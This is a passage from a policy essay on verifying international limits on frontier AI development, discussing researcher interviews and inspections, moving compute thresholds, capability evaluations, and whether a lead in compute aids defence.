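The draft agreement relies mainly on people to verify the research limits. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on related ones. They would also track where these researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if needed, asylum.

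Whether this is practical depends on how many people officials have to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Suppose officials interview each person four times a year, and one team can hold two interviews on each of 220 working days. The number of teams for 5,000 people is

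5,000 × 4 / (2 × 220) ≈ 45.

The figure for everyone at the conferences is about 640, which would be expensive but possible. Following everyone with basic knowledge would not be feasible.

Interviews and employment records should work best against a large secret project. *The Closing Window* argues that top researchers are so few that a government could struggle to recruit them in secret. Helping such people as well as watching them has a precedent. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge.

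The method is much weaker against a government that doesn't want to be found out. The draft allows the researcher's own state to sit in on interviews, which may prevent misconduct but will also discourage honest answers. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may be as unwilling to open classified research programmes to inspection as they are military data centres. Even a state with no such programme would then have no good way to prove it.

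Surprise inspections would help less with research than with chips. Under the draft, a state has to open a suspected site within 24 hours. That is too little time to remove a large cluster unnoticed, but more than enough to delete a folder of code. The Executive Council also has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory.

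The checks could also miss small groups. Scher and colleagues concede that research into alternative forms of AI might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. They propose to keep improving the checks and rely on intelligence services and whistleblowers, which is reasonable but falls well short of verification.

AI systems that do research may be the most serious problem, because they have no employer to register and can't be interviewed. The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, it wasn't clear that these could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement looks less safe now that Anthropic reports that AI leads about a quarter of its research and development. If existing models can find better training methods, inspectors will also have to monitor what people use them for. *The Closing Window* suggests that inspectors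 could either look for forbidden work among the tasks a model performs or check that chips run only approved models that can't do such work. Either would require much closer monitoring than the draft envisages, including of quite small clusters.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A regulator who wants to supervise the most advanced models can avoid most of these difficulties by raising the threshold as training runs grow. The threshold only has to separate the leading models from the rest, not hold back any capability.

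The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Training Compute Thresholds* reads this as a decision to target models at and above the current frontier. Under that definition, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 can no longer meet it once newer models surpass it, even if the older model hasn't changed. A study for the EU's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a framework for adjusting the threshold, with regular reviews and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups.

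A moving threshold keeps the number of supervised companies manageable, but it leaves older capabilities unsupervised. If the threshold rises fourfold a year and efficiency triples each year, the effective compute a developer can use without supervision grows twelvefold a year, or 144-fold in two years. A small company with no duty to test its models could then train one that would once have required safety tests.

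This may be acceptable for a reporting rule, because by the time a capability takes little compute to develop, the leading companies have had it for a while and regulators have had a chance to see how people use it. It is much less acceptable for a capability that nobody should have.

### Adding capability tests

Some researchers doubt that any compute threshold can stay reliable for long. Scholefield and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which objects that scaling laws are patterns observed in past models, not laws of nature. The relationship between compute and risk may therefore change, and a fixed threshold would then no longer identify the models that pose the most risk.

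The evidence on distillation, longer reasoning and better data supports this criticism, which weakens the case for a fixed ban more than the case for a threshold that only decides whom to examine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises regulators not to base high-stakes decisions directly on compute, but supports using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

Besides compute, regulators could consider a model's design, its number of parameters or the quality of its data. But designs are hard to quantify, the number of parameters tends to rise with compute anyway, and nobody has a standard measure of data quality. Testing what a model can do is more promising because it measures something closer to the danger.

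European law already sets a compute threshold and also lets the Commission designate a model below it as posing systemic risk because of the model's capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. A general compute threshold low enough to include ESM3 would also include many harmless models.

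Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar combination for a treaty. Auditors would examine each model above a compute threshold, along with its developer's security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Efficiency gains would matter less than under a pure cap because the auditors would judge the model itself. Someone would still have to lower the threshold from time to time, or dangerous models would fall below it and go unaudited.

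However, tests are not reliable enough to prove that a model is safe. Small changes to a question can change the result considerably, and testers can't think of every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A result that suggests danger can also be unclear. Righetti, a researcher whose argument Scholefield and colleagues describe, argues that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti recommends designing tests around evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners can do the work with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe.

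Timing is an even greater difficulty, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can copy it, and *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on an ordinary portable drive. Testing unfinished copies during training, as the MIRI draft allows, reduces this risk but does not remove it. For a capability that nobody should have, a compute limit is still useful because it applies before training begins.

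### Whether a lead in compute is enough

Using a frontier threshold means accepting that some people will eventually obtain older capabilities without supervision. Aarne and Petrie (2025) defend a version of this view in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and prove to other countries what the chips had done. Malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but Aarne and Petrie expect that the system could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely main source of international security risks.

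This position makes most sense if those with more compute stay ahead and can use their lead for defence. Suppose legal developers train with 10^27 FLOP and a hidden group with 10^25. If everyone's efficiency rises tenfold, their effective compute rises to 10^28 and 10^26 FLOP respectively, so the legal developers are still a hundred times ahead. They could use their better models to find and fix weaknesses before the hidden group exploits them.

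A strict cap on everyone would remove much of that advantage. If legal developers had to stop at 10^26 FLOP, their lead in this example would shrink from hundredfold to tenfold. Governments therefore have to choose how much to rely on defence and how much on keeping capabilities out of reach, because a measure that helps with one can weaken the other.

Scher and colleagues don't think defence will be enough. They expect attack to be much cheaper than protection for at least one dangerous technology, possibly biological weapons. They think defenders should eventually win in areas such as computer security, but they expect a period before then when AI can attack systems faster than people can secure them.

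Both sides may be right about different dangers. In computer security, a large lead probably protects the defender, who can use a better model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. A lead helps much less against a new pathogen. A better model may help design a vaccine within days, but factories still have to produce it and people still have to receive it.
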